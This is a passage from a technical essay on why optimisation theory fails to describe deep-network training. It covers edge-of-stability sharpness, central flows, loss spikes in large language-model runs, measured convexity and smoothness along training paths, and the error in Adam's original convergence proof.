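The two-weight example goes through the cycle only once because ordinary descent does not sharpen it again.

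### Why a fixed L is the wrong model

A theorem based on 2/L treats L as a property of the loss that can be known before choosing α. At the edge of stability, however, α determines how sharp the loss becomes along the trajectory. Progressive sharpening can bring a run to the sharpness limit of 2/α even when α is well below the threshold calculated from the initial sharpness. VGG's initial sharpness of 6.3 gives a threshold of 0.32, but runs at learning rates of 0.16 and 0.01 still reach their limits of 12.5 and 200. The run stays below its limit only when the learning rate is less than about 0.0009.

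This is a more serious problem than the lack of a finite L over the whole parameter space, which theorists can address by assuming smoothness only in the region the run visits. At the edge of stability, the sharpness exceeds 2/α at points on the trajectory itself, so the assumption fails even in that region.

The descent lemma is true, and it correctly describes a VGG run at a learning rate of 0.0008, but it doesn't cover the run that anyone would choose, which is fifty times faster. Adjusting the learning rate throughout training doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues tried the textbook rule of setting it to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step. The loss fell every time, but a constant learning rate of 1 divided by the *initial* sharpness did much better, even though it often raised the loss.

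### Adam, small batches and large models

Few people train networks with plain gradient descent on the full dataset, so the finding would matter less if it stopped there. Adam, the usual choice for language models, steps along a running average of recent gradients, which is called momentum. Its rescaling of each gradient entry in effect gives every parameter its own learning rate, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after this rescaling, known as the preconditioned sharpness. If Adam's rescaling stayed fixed, its limit on a quadratic would be

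(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)α)

where β₁ controls how slowly the running average changes. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/α.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that Adam's preconditioned sharpness rises to 38/α in full-batch training and stays there. Eight variants and relatives of Adam settled at or near their own limits. Under Adam, unlike gradient descent, ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising, because the rescaling adapts and shortens the steps in sharp directions. A theorem that assumes a bound on ordinary sharpness therefore fits Adam even worse than it fits gradient descent.

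With small-batch SGD, the sharpness of the full loss often does not settle at a particular value, and it tends to stay lower than with gradient descent. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) identifies a different quantity, batch sharpness, that does reach 2/α. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. SGD can be unstable when batch sharpness is above 2/α, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/α.

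Computing the sharpness of a large language model directly takes too much computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead found the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and divided 2 by it. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In small language models trained with AdamW, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate was rising, stayed at the limit while it was constant, and rose again when it decayed. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, their measure fell early and then rose through the rest of training. This is consistent with the theory for a decaying learning rate, but it doesn't show that the large model was at its limit.

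The measure also helped predict a good data mixture for fine-tuning. Engineers who fine-tune a model on mathematics mix in some of its original training data so that it doesn't lose other skills. Kalra and colleagues calculated that about 70 per cent original data would allow the largest safe learning rate. When they trained models on different mixtures, about 60 per cent original data gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

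The link between learning rate and sharpness may cause problems in fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tracked a proxy for sharpness in five language models and found that it rose during pretraining. The paper attributes this rise to the decaying learning rate and argues that sharper models lose more of their existing abilities in fine-tuning.

### Central flows: a theory that predicts trajectories

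If the exact swings are chaotic, perhaps their average is easier to predict. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, followed this idea. Averaged over time, the displacement x is zero, so the term that produces the swings cancels out of the gradient formula above. The term with x² does not. This gives a smooth path, the central flow:

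dw/dt = −α[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². They found σ² by requiring that the sharpness stay exactly at 2/α. If σ² were smaller, the sharpness would go on rising, and if it were larger, the sharpness would fall. Only one value balances the two effects:

σ² = −2∇S(w)ᵀ∇f(w) / ‖∇S(w)‖²

Below the limit, σ² is zero and the path is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A more general version allows swings in several directions at once.

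The flow gives numerical predictions about a run. For example, when one direction is unstable, the average training loss should exceed the loss on the flow by σ²/α, so at a learning rate of 0.01, swings with an average square of 0.0001 should add 0.01 to the loss. The loss on the flow never rises, so it measures progress that is hard to see in the jagged training curve.

Cohen and colleagues tested the predictions on six types of network, including a Transformer, with two losses each. The flow and the real optimiser started from the same parameters and in most cases stayed close for the whole run, while gradient flow drifted away from the optimiser after the sharpness reached its limit. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. In one image network, it did so with three unstable directions at once, although the individual swings looked erratic.

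This is much stronger evidence than a proof under convenient assumptions, because the runs could have contradicted the theory. But the derivation is informal and relies on the observation that the sharpness stops at 2/α. The flow doesn't explain why networks sharpen. The tests used small networks and full batches, since following the flow takes far more computation than training. The flow is less accurate for cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models, and for networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The error also grows with the learning rate. At very high rates, a real run sometimes diverges in the middle of training but the central flow never does, so an engineer could not use the flow to rule out divergence, the failure that matters most.

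Five papers from 2026 extend this work. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* derives the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in a stated regime, which partly answers the complaint that the argument was only heuristic. *Rod Flow* follows both the midpoint of the swings and their extent, like the centre and length of a rod. On a test loss with two parameters, it tracks gradient descent precisely, whereas the central flow only follows the boundary at 2/α. *Edge Flow* gives the size of the swings its own equation, so the size lags behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces the overshoot when a run first crosses the limit, which the central flow leaves out. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* shows that the central flow is an average of the rod flow and derives new central flows for momentum, which the 2024 theory did not cover.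 *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* extends the rod model to Adam.

*Product-Stability* (2026), a recent paper of the traditional kind, proves that gradient descent can converge at the edge of stability under a less restrictive condition than those in earlier proofs, which covered only minimal examples. The theorem describes the regime in which training takes place, but a user must still find out whether a given network meets the condition.

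### Loss spikes in large runs

The swings at the edge of stability are usually harmless, but large training runs also have bigger jumps in the loss, called loss spikes. Some disappear within a few steps, but others ruin the model unless somebody intervenes, and the run may already have used weeks of computing time when they occur.

According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. Its engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The team that trained OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

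Spikes still occur in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, whose developers still relied on restarts and rollbacks. In an earlier model from the same project, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the most comparable new model, which has 32 billion parameters, only 52 per cent did, so early stability did not guarantee stability later. The gradient norm, which appears in the convergence theorems, was a poor predictor of spikes.

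The theory does explain some loss spikes. *COPUS* describes one that can occur when engineers increase the batch size during a run and raise the learning rate to match. Adam's running measure of gradient size still reflects the old batches, so the new learning rate is above the stability limit for a few steps. The loss jumps, then recovers once the measure reflects the new batches. Cohen and colleagues likewise attribute the bumps and spikes that others had seen in full-batch Adam to instability at the edge of stability.

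### Where the remedies came from

Warm-up means starting with a small learning rate and raising it gradually, over 2,000 steps in OLMo-2. Researchers found it by trial. The 2015 ResNet paper used it because a 110-layer image-recognition network had trouble starting to learn at the intended rate. The edge of stability now offers an explanation of why warm-up helps. A high learning rate at a sharp starting point causes violent swings. Raising the rate gradually lowers the limit on sharpness, 2/α, slowly enough for small swings to bring the sharpness down. Kalra and colleagues observed this fall in sharpness during warm-up.

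Researchers who trained recurrent networks, which process text one item at a time, used gradient clipping to control gradients that occasionally became enormous. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio then justified it geometrically in the early 2010s, arguing that the loss of such networks has steep cliffs where a single unclipped step can move the parameters far away. Theorems that justify clipping under relaxed smoothness conditions came years later.

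Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to stop the inputs of each layer from shifting during training, but this is probably not why it works. In 2018 Santurkar and colleagues added such shifts back on purpose and found that the method still worked well. Details of normalisation can also determine whether a run is smooth or spiky. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the normalisation layers had adjustable scales. In these experiments the scales greatly reduced the short spikes, an effect that no convergence theorem had pointed to.

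MuonClip is a recent remedy that also came from trial. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported it in 2025 for Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters. An earlier, smaller run with the optimiser Muon had produced attention scores above 1,000. These scores determine how much weight the model gives one word when processing another. MuonClip sets a ceiling of 100. If the highest score in one part of the network reaches 400, the method halves both of the weight matrices whose product determines the scores, which divides the score by four. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training. However, nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without MuonClip for comparison, and Moonshot gave no theorem that rules out spikes.

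### A spike that exact mathematics rules out

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure that they call a "time-bomb spike". A model with 404 million parameters trained normally for most of a very long run at a high learning rate. Then its loss began to rise and never recovered. They traced the problem to the network's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The model turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

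SGD updates to this layer don't change the average score, because the gradient entries for the different tokens sum to zero. Adam divides the entries by different amounts, so they no longer cancel and the average can drift. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, the drift would not affect the predictions or the rest of training.

Computers, however, round numbers, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only every fourth whole number around 1,000. Scores of 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,000, although the token with the higher score should be 2.7 times as likely as the other. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rounding error in the last layer grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and 32-bit precision in that layer prevented it over the lengths they tested.

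They fixed the problem by training only the last layer with SGD and momentum. The cancellation argument suggested this remedy, but the same theory, taken literally, implies that no remedy is needed. The theorems discussed so far all assume exact arithmetic, usually without listing it among their assumptions. The experiments used small models and deliberately high learning rates, so they don't show how often rounding causes spikes in the largest runs. Separate tests on short spikes do cast doubt on the common response of skipping the batch that triggered a spike, since this only postponed the next one.

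## Measuring the assumptions during real training runs

A proof rarely needs the full strength of its assumptions. Convexity is a condition on every pair of points in parameter space, but a typical convex proof uses only one inequality, and only at the points the run visits. Tran and colleagues therefore identified the quantity that each common type of proof relies on and measured it during training. If that quantity behaves as the proof requires, the proof may explain the run even though the global assumption is false. Otherwise, training must have worked for some other reason.

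They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They also trained two language models, BERT (about 110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (about 124 million), for a million steps each. They used both AdamW and SGD with momentum, and repeated the runs with constant learning rates. For comparison, they looked at simple convex problems such as logistic regression.

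### Where a convex proof uses convexity

Let v be a reference point with a low loss, standing in for the unknown minimum. A step of SGD with batch gradient gₜ changes the squared distance to v as follows:

‖wₜ₊₁ − v‖² = ‖wₜ − v‖² − 2α gₜᵀ(wₜ − v) + α²‖gₜ‖²

Add this up over T steps. All the distances cancel except the first and the last, and the last cannot be negative, so

average of gₜᵀ(wₜ − v) ≤ ‖w₀ − v‖²/(2αT) + (α/2) · average of ‖gₜ‖²

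So far this is only algebra, and it holds for any loss. Convexity enters once, at the end, to guarantee that the average of f(wₜ) − f(v) is no larger than the left-hand side (apart from batch noise, which averages out). The convexity ratio measures how nearly this last step works:

convexity ratio = Σ gₜᵀ(wₜ − v) / Σ (f(wₜ) − f(v))

For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. For any positive ratio c, the proof still works and the bound on the loss is 1/c times the convex one, so a ratio of 0.5 doubles the bound. A negative ratio gives no bound.

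Tran and colleagues found ratios above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 on BERT, so the convex guarantee still holds on these tasks, weakened by a factor of at most two and ten respectively. The ratio was negative on GPT-2, the closest of the four to a modern language model. This makes it more surprising that convex theory successfully predicts learning-rate schedules for such models.

The ratio also depends on the choice of v. In the two-weight network, the loss at (0.5, 1) is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). Measured towards the minimum at (1, 1), the ratio is 2, which is more than convexity requires. Measured towards the equally good minimum at (−1, −1), it is −10. A positive ratio therefore shows only that steps against the gradient led, on the whole, towards the chosen v, and not that the loss is nearly convex.

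Measurements over short distances are more favourable to the assumptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares pairs of updates that SGD might have made from the same point, and the loss always looks convex between them. But the loss can rise steeply on the straight line from an early point in training to the final one, so the whole run need not take place in one convex basin. *No Wrong Turns*, by Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, studies related quantities along optimisation paths, including the restricted secant inequality, which requires the gradient to have a large enough component pointing away from the solution. Like the convexity ratio, this inequality concerns the direction of travel and can hold on a path through a very non-convex landscape.

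### Smoothness along the path

For smoothness, Tran and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed over one step, relative to the length of the step:

instantaneous smoothness = ‖∇f(wₜ; z) − ∇f(wₜ₋₁; z)‖ / ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖

Both gradients use the same batch z, so the ratio reflects a change in position, not in data. The researchers tracked its running average and maximum.

With well-tuned learning-rate schedules, the values did appear to have an upper limit, but in many cases it was between 1,000 and 1,000,000. At a learning rate of 0.1, the rate used for SGD on the photographs, the descent lemma requires L to be below 20.

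The measured smoothness also depended on the learning-rate schedule. It rose whenever the learning rate fell, including at each sudden cut in the ImageNet runs. With a constant learning rate, it usually dropped at first, then climbed to a plateau. We would expect this pattern from the edge of stability, and in two small test networks the measure closely followed the sharpness.

### Update correlation

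A large L does not by itself refute the usual proof. In the proof, the loss falls because each step goes downhill, and a direct test of this is whether the inner product of the gradient and the step is negative. But the test is biased if it uses the gradient on the current batch. The optimiser computes its step from that batch, so the step nearly always goes downhill for that batch, even if it is useless for the rest of the data.

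Tran and colleagues avoided the bias by taking the gradient at the end of the step, on a fresh batch:

update correlation = ∇f(wₜ₊₁; zₜ₊₁)ᵀ(wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

A negative value means the loss is still falling in the direction of the last step when the step ends, while a positive value means the step has gone past the lowest point in that direction.

On the convex problems, the average was negative, as theory predicts. In all but one of the deep-learning runs, it was positive even though the loss was falling. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text collection, and even there the average became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or switched to another collection. They did not determine the cause. One possibility is that neighbouring batches of unshuffled text resemble each other, so the next batch is not fully independent of the last.

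How damaging is a positive value? For gradient descent without noise, smoothness gives

∇f(w′)ᵀ(w′ − w) ≤ −α(1 − αL)‖∇f(w)‖²

so the update correlation cannot be positive if α is at most 1/L, the range that most theorems use. Between 1/L and 2/L it can be. On the parabola f(x) = 50x², a step from x = 1 at a learning rate of 0.019 lands at −0.9. The gradient there is −90 and the step was −1.9, so the update correlation is +171, yet the loss has fallen from 50 to 40.5.

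Tran and colleagues write that every analysis they know of that is based on downhill steps also predicts a negative update correlation. The parabola is a small exception, since the descent lemma covers it. It also suggests that the positive values probably came from the networks bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley while making slow progress along its floor, an explanation that Tran and colleagues also favour. A theorem that assumes a learning rate small enough to prevent this bouncing does not describe these runs.

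### Making the accounting exact

Tran and colleagues also tested an alternative that needs neither convexity nor smoothness. Suppose the optimiser has computed a step Δ. Before taking it, the computer draws a random number s from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and moves by sΔ instead. Integration by parts then gives

E[f(w + sΔ) − f(w)] = E[∇f(w + sΔ)ᵀΔ]

The left-hand side is the expected change in the loss, and the right-hand side is an inner product that we can estimate from a fresh batch. The two are exactly equal for any differentiable loss that doesn't grow too fast, because the designer deliberately added the randomness.

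In runs on CIFAR-10, BERT and GPT-2 with this random scaling, the running total of the inner product fell and closely matched that of the changes in loss. The running total of the ordinary update correlation was positive and kept growing, so it had the wrong sign as a measure of progress.

The identity measures progress but does not guarantee it. On the parabola, random scaling halves the largest learning rate at which the loss falls on average, from 0.02 to 0.01, because it makes some steps several times longer than planned. Theorists can use the identity to prove convergence, but the proofs show, roughly, that the gradient is small when averaged over a cluster of nearby points, which is weaker than showing that it is small at one point.

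### Gradients that do not shrink

Most non-convex theorems guarantee a small gradient, and Tran and colleagues also checked whether the gradient of the full loss shrank during training. It did on CIFAR-10, and on BERT with AdamW. On GPT-2 it hardly decreased, although the model kept improving, and on ImageNet it grew. If success is measured by the gradient norm, the ImageNet runs were moving away from their goal.

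The choice of goal can also reverse comparisons between methods. Kim and Yun's *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization* studies the worst case for SGD, Muon and a method that uses only the signs of the gradient entries, each with and without momentum. It shows that the lower bound on the average gradient norm with momentum can exceed the upper bound without it, even when each version uses its best constant learning rate. By this measure, momentum can do worse in the worst case, although it often speeds up training in practice.

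### Two verdicts from one study

The 2024 version of Tran and colleagues' paper concluded that none of the assumptions they tested reliably captured optimisation performance. In October 2025 they revised it under a new title, *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*. The new abstract still says that analyses based on smoothness fail in most scenarios, but adds that the key identities of convex analysis often hold, even though the loss is not convex.

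The main change in the revision is to separate an assumption from the proof step that uses it. The loss is not convex for these networks under either title. But a convexity ratio of 0.5 counts as a partial success if the question is whether a convex proof still gives a useful bound, even though it counts as a failure when testing whether the loss is convex.

"Often" overstates the result, given the negative ratio on GPT-2. The revised paper's closing section is less favourable than its abstract, and the stated conclusion there is still that the commonly assumed identities do not hold in most cases. A fair reading is that convex analysis can explain some of the runs up to a constant factor, while the standard smoothness analysis explains very few.

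### Letting the smoothness constant grow with the gradient

Theorists have not simply accepted the failure of smoothness. The best-known repair comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*. They measured local smoothness while training an LSTM, an older kind of language model, and noticed that it was high where the gradient was long. They turned this observation into an assumption. A loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

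‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖ for all w

where ‖∇²f(w)‖ is the largest curvature at w, in absolute value. Ordinary smoothness is the special case L₁ = 0.

For example, the function f(x) = x⁴ is (16, 1)-smooth, although no finite L exists because its curvature, 12x², grows without limit. Its gradient has length 4|x|³, which grows faster than the curvature, and 12x² is never more than 16 + 4|x|³.

It also shows why clipping helps. Starting from x = 10, gradient descent diverges at any learning rate above 0.005. At 0.004 it is stable, but it takes about 1,700 steps to bring the gradient down to 0.01, because a learning rate small enough for the steep slope is much smaller than necessary near the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.05 and clipping at a gradient length of 10, the run first moves in steps of 0.5, then continues as ordinary gradient descent, and takes about 150 steps in total.

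Zhang and colleagues proved that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose L₀ = L₁ = 1, the loss starts 10 above its minimum, and the goal is a gradient norm of 0.01. Clipped gradient descent needs at most about 2 million steps. If the gradient norm can reach a million at points where the loss is no higher than at the start, then for every fixed learning rate there is a loss function on which unclipped gradient descent needs at least 840 million steps.

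The experiments support the assumption in some training runs but not in others. The link between curvature and gradient length was strong in the default training of the LSTM but absent in the default training of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. It did appear when Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet20 with clipping and a large learning rate. They suggest that clipping lets a run cross sharp regions safely, whereas an unclipped run needs a small learning rate and stays where the curvature hardly varies. If so, whether the assumption appears to hold depends partly on the optimiser whose success it is meant to explain.

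Like the old assumption, the new one does not hold globally on the two-weight network. At (1000, 0.001), the loss and the gradient are both zero but the sharpness is a million, so L₀ must be at least a million. Points further along the same curve of perfect solutions require a still larger L₀. Requiring the assumption only near points where the loss is no higher than at the start, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't help, because all these solutions have zero loss. Proofs under the relaxed assumption also rely on steps that go downhill, so the positive update correlations are a problem for them too.

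### Separate constants for each layer

Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, took the repair further. Their subject was Muon and a related optimiser, Scion, which treat each layer's weight matrix as a unit and measure distance differently in different layers. Earlier proofs for these methods used one smoothness constant for the whole network and recommended tiny learning rates. Riabinin and colleagues gave every layer i its own pair of constants:

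‖∇ᵢf(X) − ∇ᵢf(Y)‖ ≤ (Lᵢ⁰ + Lᵢ¹‖∇ᵢf(X)‖) ‖Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖

Here X and Y are two settings of all the weights, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are their values in layer i, and ∇ᵢf is that layer's part of the gradient. In the theorem for noiseless training, each step moves layer i a distance of ‖∇ᵢf‖/(Lᵢ⁰ + Lᵢ¹‖∇ᵢf‖), which is close to 1/Lᵢ¹ when Lᵢ⁰ is near zero.

To test this, they trained NanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps with Scion. At each step they divided the change in a layer's gradient by the distance the layer had moved, then chose the constants Lᵢ⁰ and Lᵢ¹ that best fitted these ratios. Lᵢ⁰ was near zero in every layer. Lᵢ¹ was about 70 in the main layers and 1.3 in the embedding layer, which converts tokens to lists of numbers. The theorem therefore recommends learning rates of about 0.014 for the main layers and 0.77 for the embedding layer. Another team had found values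 of 0.018 and 1.08 by trial.

When checked on a real run, the assumption yields nearly the right learning rate, but the measurement method could produce this agreement by itself. The result may therefore not count against the Goodhart reading, under which we should not expect such a success.

Scion moves each layer by a fixed distance tᵢ, its learning rate, at every step, so every ratio has tᵢ as its denominator. The numerator compares gradients from two different batches, whereas Tran and colleagues used the same batch twice. If noise dominates, the two gradients are almost unrelated, and the difference between two unrelated vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either. The ratio is then about 1.4‖∇ᵢf‖/tᵢ, with the batch gradient in place of ∇ᵢf. That fits the model with Lᵢ⁰ = 0 and Lᵢ¹ = 1.4/tᵢ, whatever the shape of the loss. The recommended learning rate, 1/Lᵢ¹, is then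 roughly 0.7 times the one already in use.

The published figures are close to this. The recommendation is 0.78 times the learning rate in the main layers and 0.71 times in the embedding layer. This doesn't prove that noise explains the match, but repeating the fit on a run with learning rates ten times smaller could settle it. If the recommendations also shrink about tenfold, they reflect the run's settings.

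This objection applies less to two other experiments by Riabinin and colleagues. In one, they trained a small image network on full batches, which removes the noise. The smoothness model again fitted well, with Lᵢ¹ about 3 in most layers and 0.03 in the last. But the last layer also took much longer steps, which lowers its ratio if its gradient changes by a similar proportion to the other layers'. In the other, they trained NanoGPT with AdamW, which does not use Scion's layer-by-layer distances, and found a similar gap between the embedding layer and the others. The difference between layers is therefore probably not due only to Scion's settings.

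### What a good fit on one run establishes

Taken literally, the layer-wise assumption is false for any network whose layers interact. If two settings of the weights agree in layer i, the right-hand side is zero, so the assumption requires that layer's gradient to be the same at both, however much the other layers differ. In the two-weight network, the slope for the first weight is 2 at (1, 2) and 6 at (1, 3), even though the first weight is 1 at both points.

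Riabinin and colleagues note that their proofs need the condition to hold only between one step and the next, not globally. This weaker assumption is far more believable, and measurements can test it. But measuring only at the two ends of a step misses what happens in between, and an argument like the descent lemma requires adding up the slope along the whole line.

Shulgin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), which includes this work, shows that the layer-wise model tracks the measured smoothness better than a single constant does, and that smoothness varies a great deal between layers. The second finding is more informative, because a formula with two adjustable constants includes the one-constant formula as a special case and so cannot fit worse if both minimise the same error.

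A good fit on one run therefore supports a description of that run. It can show that one global constant is a poor summary and suggest which layers need longer steps. It doesn't show whether the same constants would hold at another learning rate, which an engineer needs to know when choosing one. The evidence also excludes runs that diverged, since the fit uses a setting already known to work well.

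The recommendation of 1/Lᵢ¹ also comes from the noiseless theorem, but the NanoGPT run was noisy. In Riabinin and colleagues' theorem for noisy training, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−3/4), where k is the number of steps, so it falls about 600-fold over 5,000 steps. In the run it stayed constant. They list the missing theory for such cases as an open problem, along with their assumptions that noise variance is bounded and that updates are exact, though real implementations only approximate these updates. Shulgin's thesis studies inexact updates and finds that less exact ones need smaller learning rates, which experiments on NanoGPT confirm.

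A harder test is to fit an approximation at one moment and use it to predict what comes next. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) does this for the pretraining of language models. At every tenth of the training budget, the experimenters saved the model, replaced the true loss with an approximation built around that point, and trained on the approximation for another tenth. They then evaluated the resulting parameters on the real model. Approximations from early in training soon became inaccurate. From the middle of training onwards, the better of two versions predicted the fall in the loss to within 10 per cent for about 5 to 10 per cent of the training budget. The purely quadratic version began to match only after 60 per cent of training. This test can detect when the assumption fails, as it did early in training, and shows roughly how long one can rely on it.

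### Interpolation

The smoothness assumptions do not restrict gradient noise, which keeps the error bound for SGD at a constant learning rate from falling to zero. Interpolation is the assumption that one setting of the parameters fits every training example exactly. The gradient of each example's loss is then zero at that setting, so the noise disappears there and the bound can fall to zero.

Proofs for non-convex losses usually need a stronger version, the strong growth condition:

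E‖∇fᵢ(w)‖² ≤ ρ‖∇f(w)‖² for all w

This says that batch gradients are short wherever the full gradient is short. Put into the descent lemma, it gives

E f(w′) ≤ f(w) − α(1 − αLρ/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

which is the noiseless inequality with Lρ in place of L. SGD therefore converges at a constant learning rate of 1/(Lρ), and only ρ times more slowly than gradient descent. With L = 100, ρ = 10, a million steps and a starting loss 10 above the minimum, the bound on the gradient norm is about 0.14, compared with 0.3 under the usual noise assumption. The larger gain comes later, because further steps now shrink the bound as quickly as they do without noise.

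Interpolation is a reasonable assumption for some image models. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, or more than 200 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and standard networks can memorise even random labels. Cross-entropy loss can come very close to zero but never reaches it, because the model's scores would have to grow without limit.

Language is different because the same words can have more than one continuation. Suppose a phrase appears twice in the training data, followed once by "tea" and once by "coffee". The best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on both examples. The gradient with respect to the scores for "tea" and "coffee" is then (−½, ½) on the first example and (½, −½) on the second. These average to zero, but neither is zero, so the noise remains even at the best possible solution and the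 floor applies again.

A model with enough parameters could in principle memorise long passages whose exact context never recurs, but large language models do not have that many. Kimi K2, for example, had about one parameter for every 15 training tokens, while ResNet18 had about 200 for every training image. A model that sees most of its data only once also has little chance to fit each example exactly.

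If a run is approaching a point that fits every example, its gradient noise should shrink towards zero. Tran and colleagues measured this noise and found that it did not shrink in every experiment, even where training made steady progress.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out points where the gradient is small but the loss is high, has a similar weakness. According to Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues, showing that it holds for a deep network requires a large and often impractical number of extra parameters. Engineers have instead been moving towards training language models on more data per parameter.

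## Adam: a flawed proof, a correct counterexample and little change in practice

The optimiser Adam was introduced with a convergence proof. A few years later, other researchers found an error in the proof and showed that the theorem itself was false. Adam was already the standard choice for much of deep learning and remained so, which makes its history a good test of how much engineers lose when a proof fails.

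### How Adam chooses its steps

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave every parameter its own effective learning rate. Let gₜ be one parameter's entry in the batch gradient at step t. For that parameter, the computer does the following:

1. It updates a running average of gradients: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ.
2. It updates a running average of squared gradients: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².
3. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so it divides mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ.
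4. With these corrected values, it changes the parameter by −αmₜ/(√vₜ + ε).

The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. At these settings, mₜ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps, and vₜ roughly the last thousand. On the first step, after correction, mₜ equals the gradient and √vₜ equals its size, so a parameter moves by 0.001 whether its gradient is 10 or 0.1.

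### The claim and the error

Kingma and Ba analysed Adam as a method for online convex optimisation, in which a new convex loss fₜ arrives at every step. In training, fₜ would be the loss on the next batch. Success is measured by regret, the total loss of the run minus the total loss at the best fixed point x*:

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x*)

Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps would make the bound ten times smaller. The theorem assumes that gradients are bounded, that the parameters stay in a bounded region, that α shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and that β₁ decays towards zero, though engineers usually keep β₁ fixed. Kingma and Ba also wrote that their analysis does not apply to non-convex problems, and they relied on experiments for neural networks, so the theorem would not have covered network training even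 if it had been true.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a paper first presented in 2018, located the error. Like the convex argument in the previous section, the proof adds up squared distances to the best point. In Adam's case each squared distance has a weight, √vₜ/αₜ, which is the inverse of the parameter's effective learning rate. The sum then contains terms of the form

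(√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁)(xₜ − x*)²

If the first bracket is never negative, we can replace every squared distance with its largest possible value, D². The brackets then cancel in sequence, leaving D²√v_T/α_T. But if a bracket is negative, a larger distance makes the term smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

Kingma and Ba had wrongly assumed that the bracket is never negative. This is true of SGD with a shrinking learning rate, and of AdaGrad, an older method that keeps every past gradient at full weight. Adam gives old gradients less and less weight, so some time after a large gradient, vₜ falls and the effective learning rate can rise again. Reddi and colleagues also found problems in two of the proof's lemmas.

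### A loss on which Adam goes the wrong way

Adam's convergence theorem could still have been true despite its flawed proof, so Reddi and colleagues built a counterexample. It has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C above 2. Three consecutive losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam instead goes to x = +1, the worst fixed choice.

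If C = 3, then β₂ = 0.1, and vₜ soon settles into a cycle of three values. The table shows how far x moves at each step of the cycle, in multiples of α, when α is small and x is away from the boundaries. The last column is for AMSGrad, the fix Reddi and colleagues proposed.

| Gradient | vₜ | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
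| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

In gradient descent, the gradient of 3 outweighs the other two. Adam divides it by nearly its own size, so the step is about one unit. By the next step, that gradient's contribution to vₜ has mostly decayed, so the two smaller gradients each produce a step almost as long in the wrong direction. Adam drifts to +1 and stays there. Its total loss over every three steps is then about 2 higher than it would be at −1, so its average regret stays near 2/3 however long the run.

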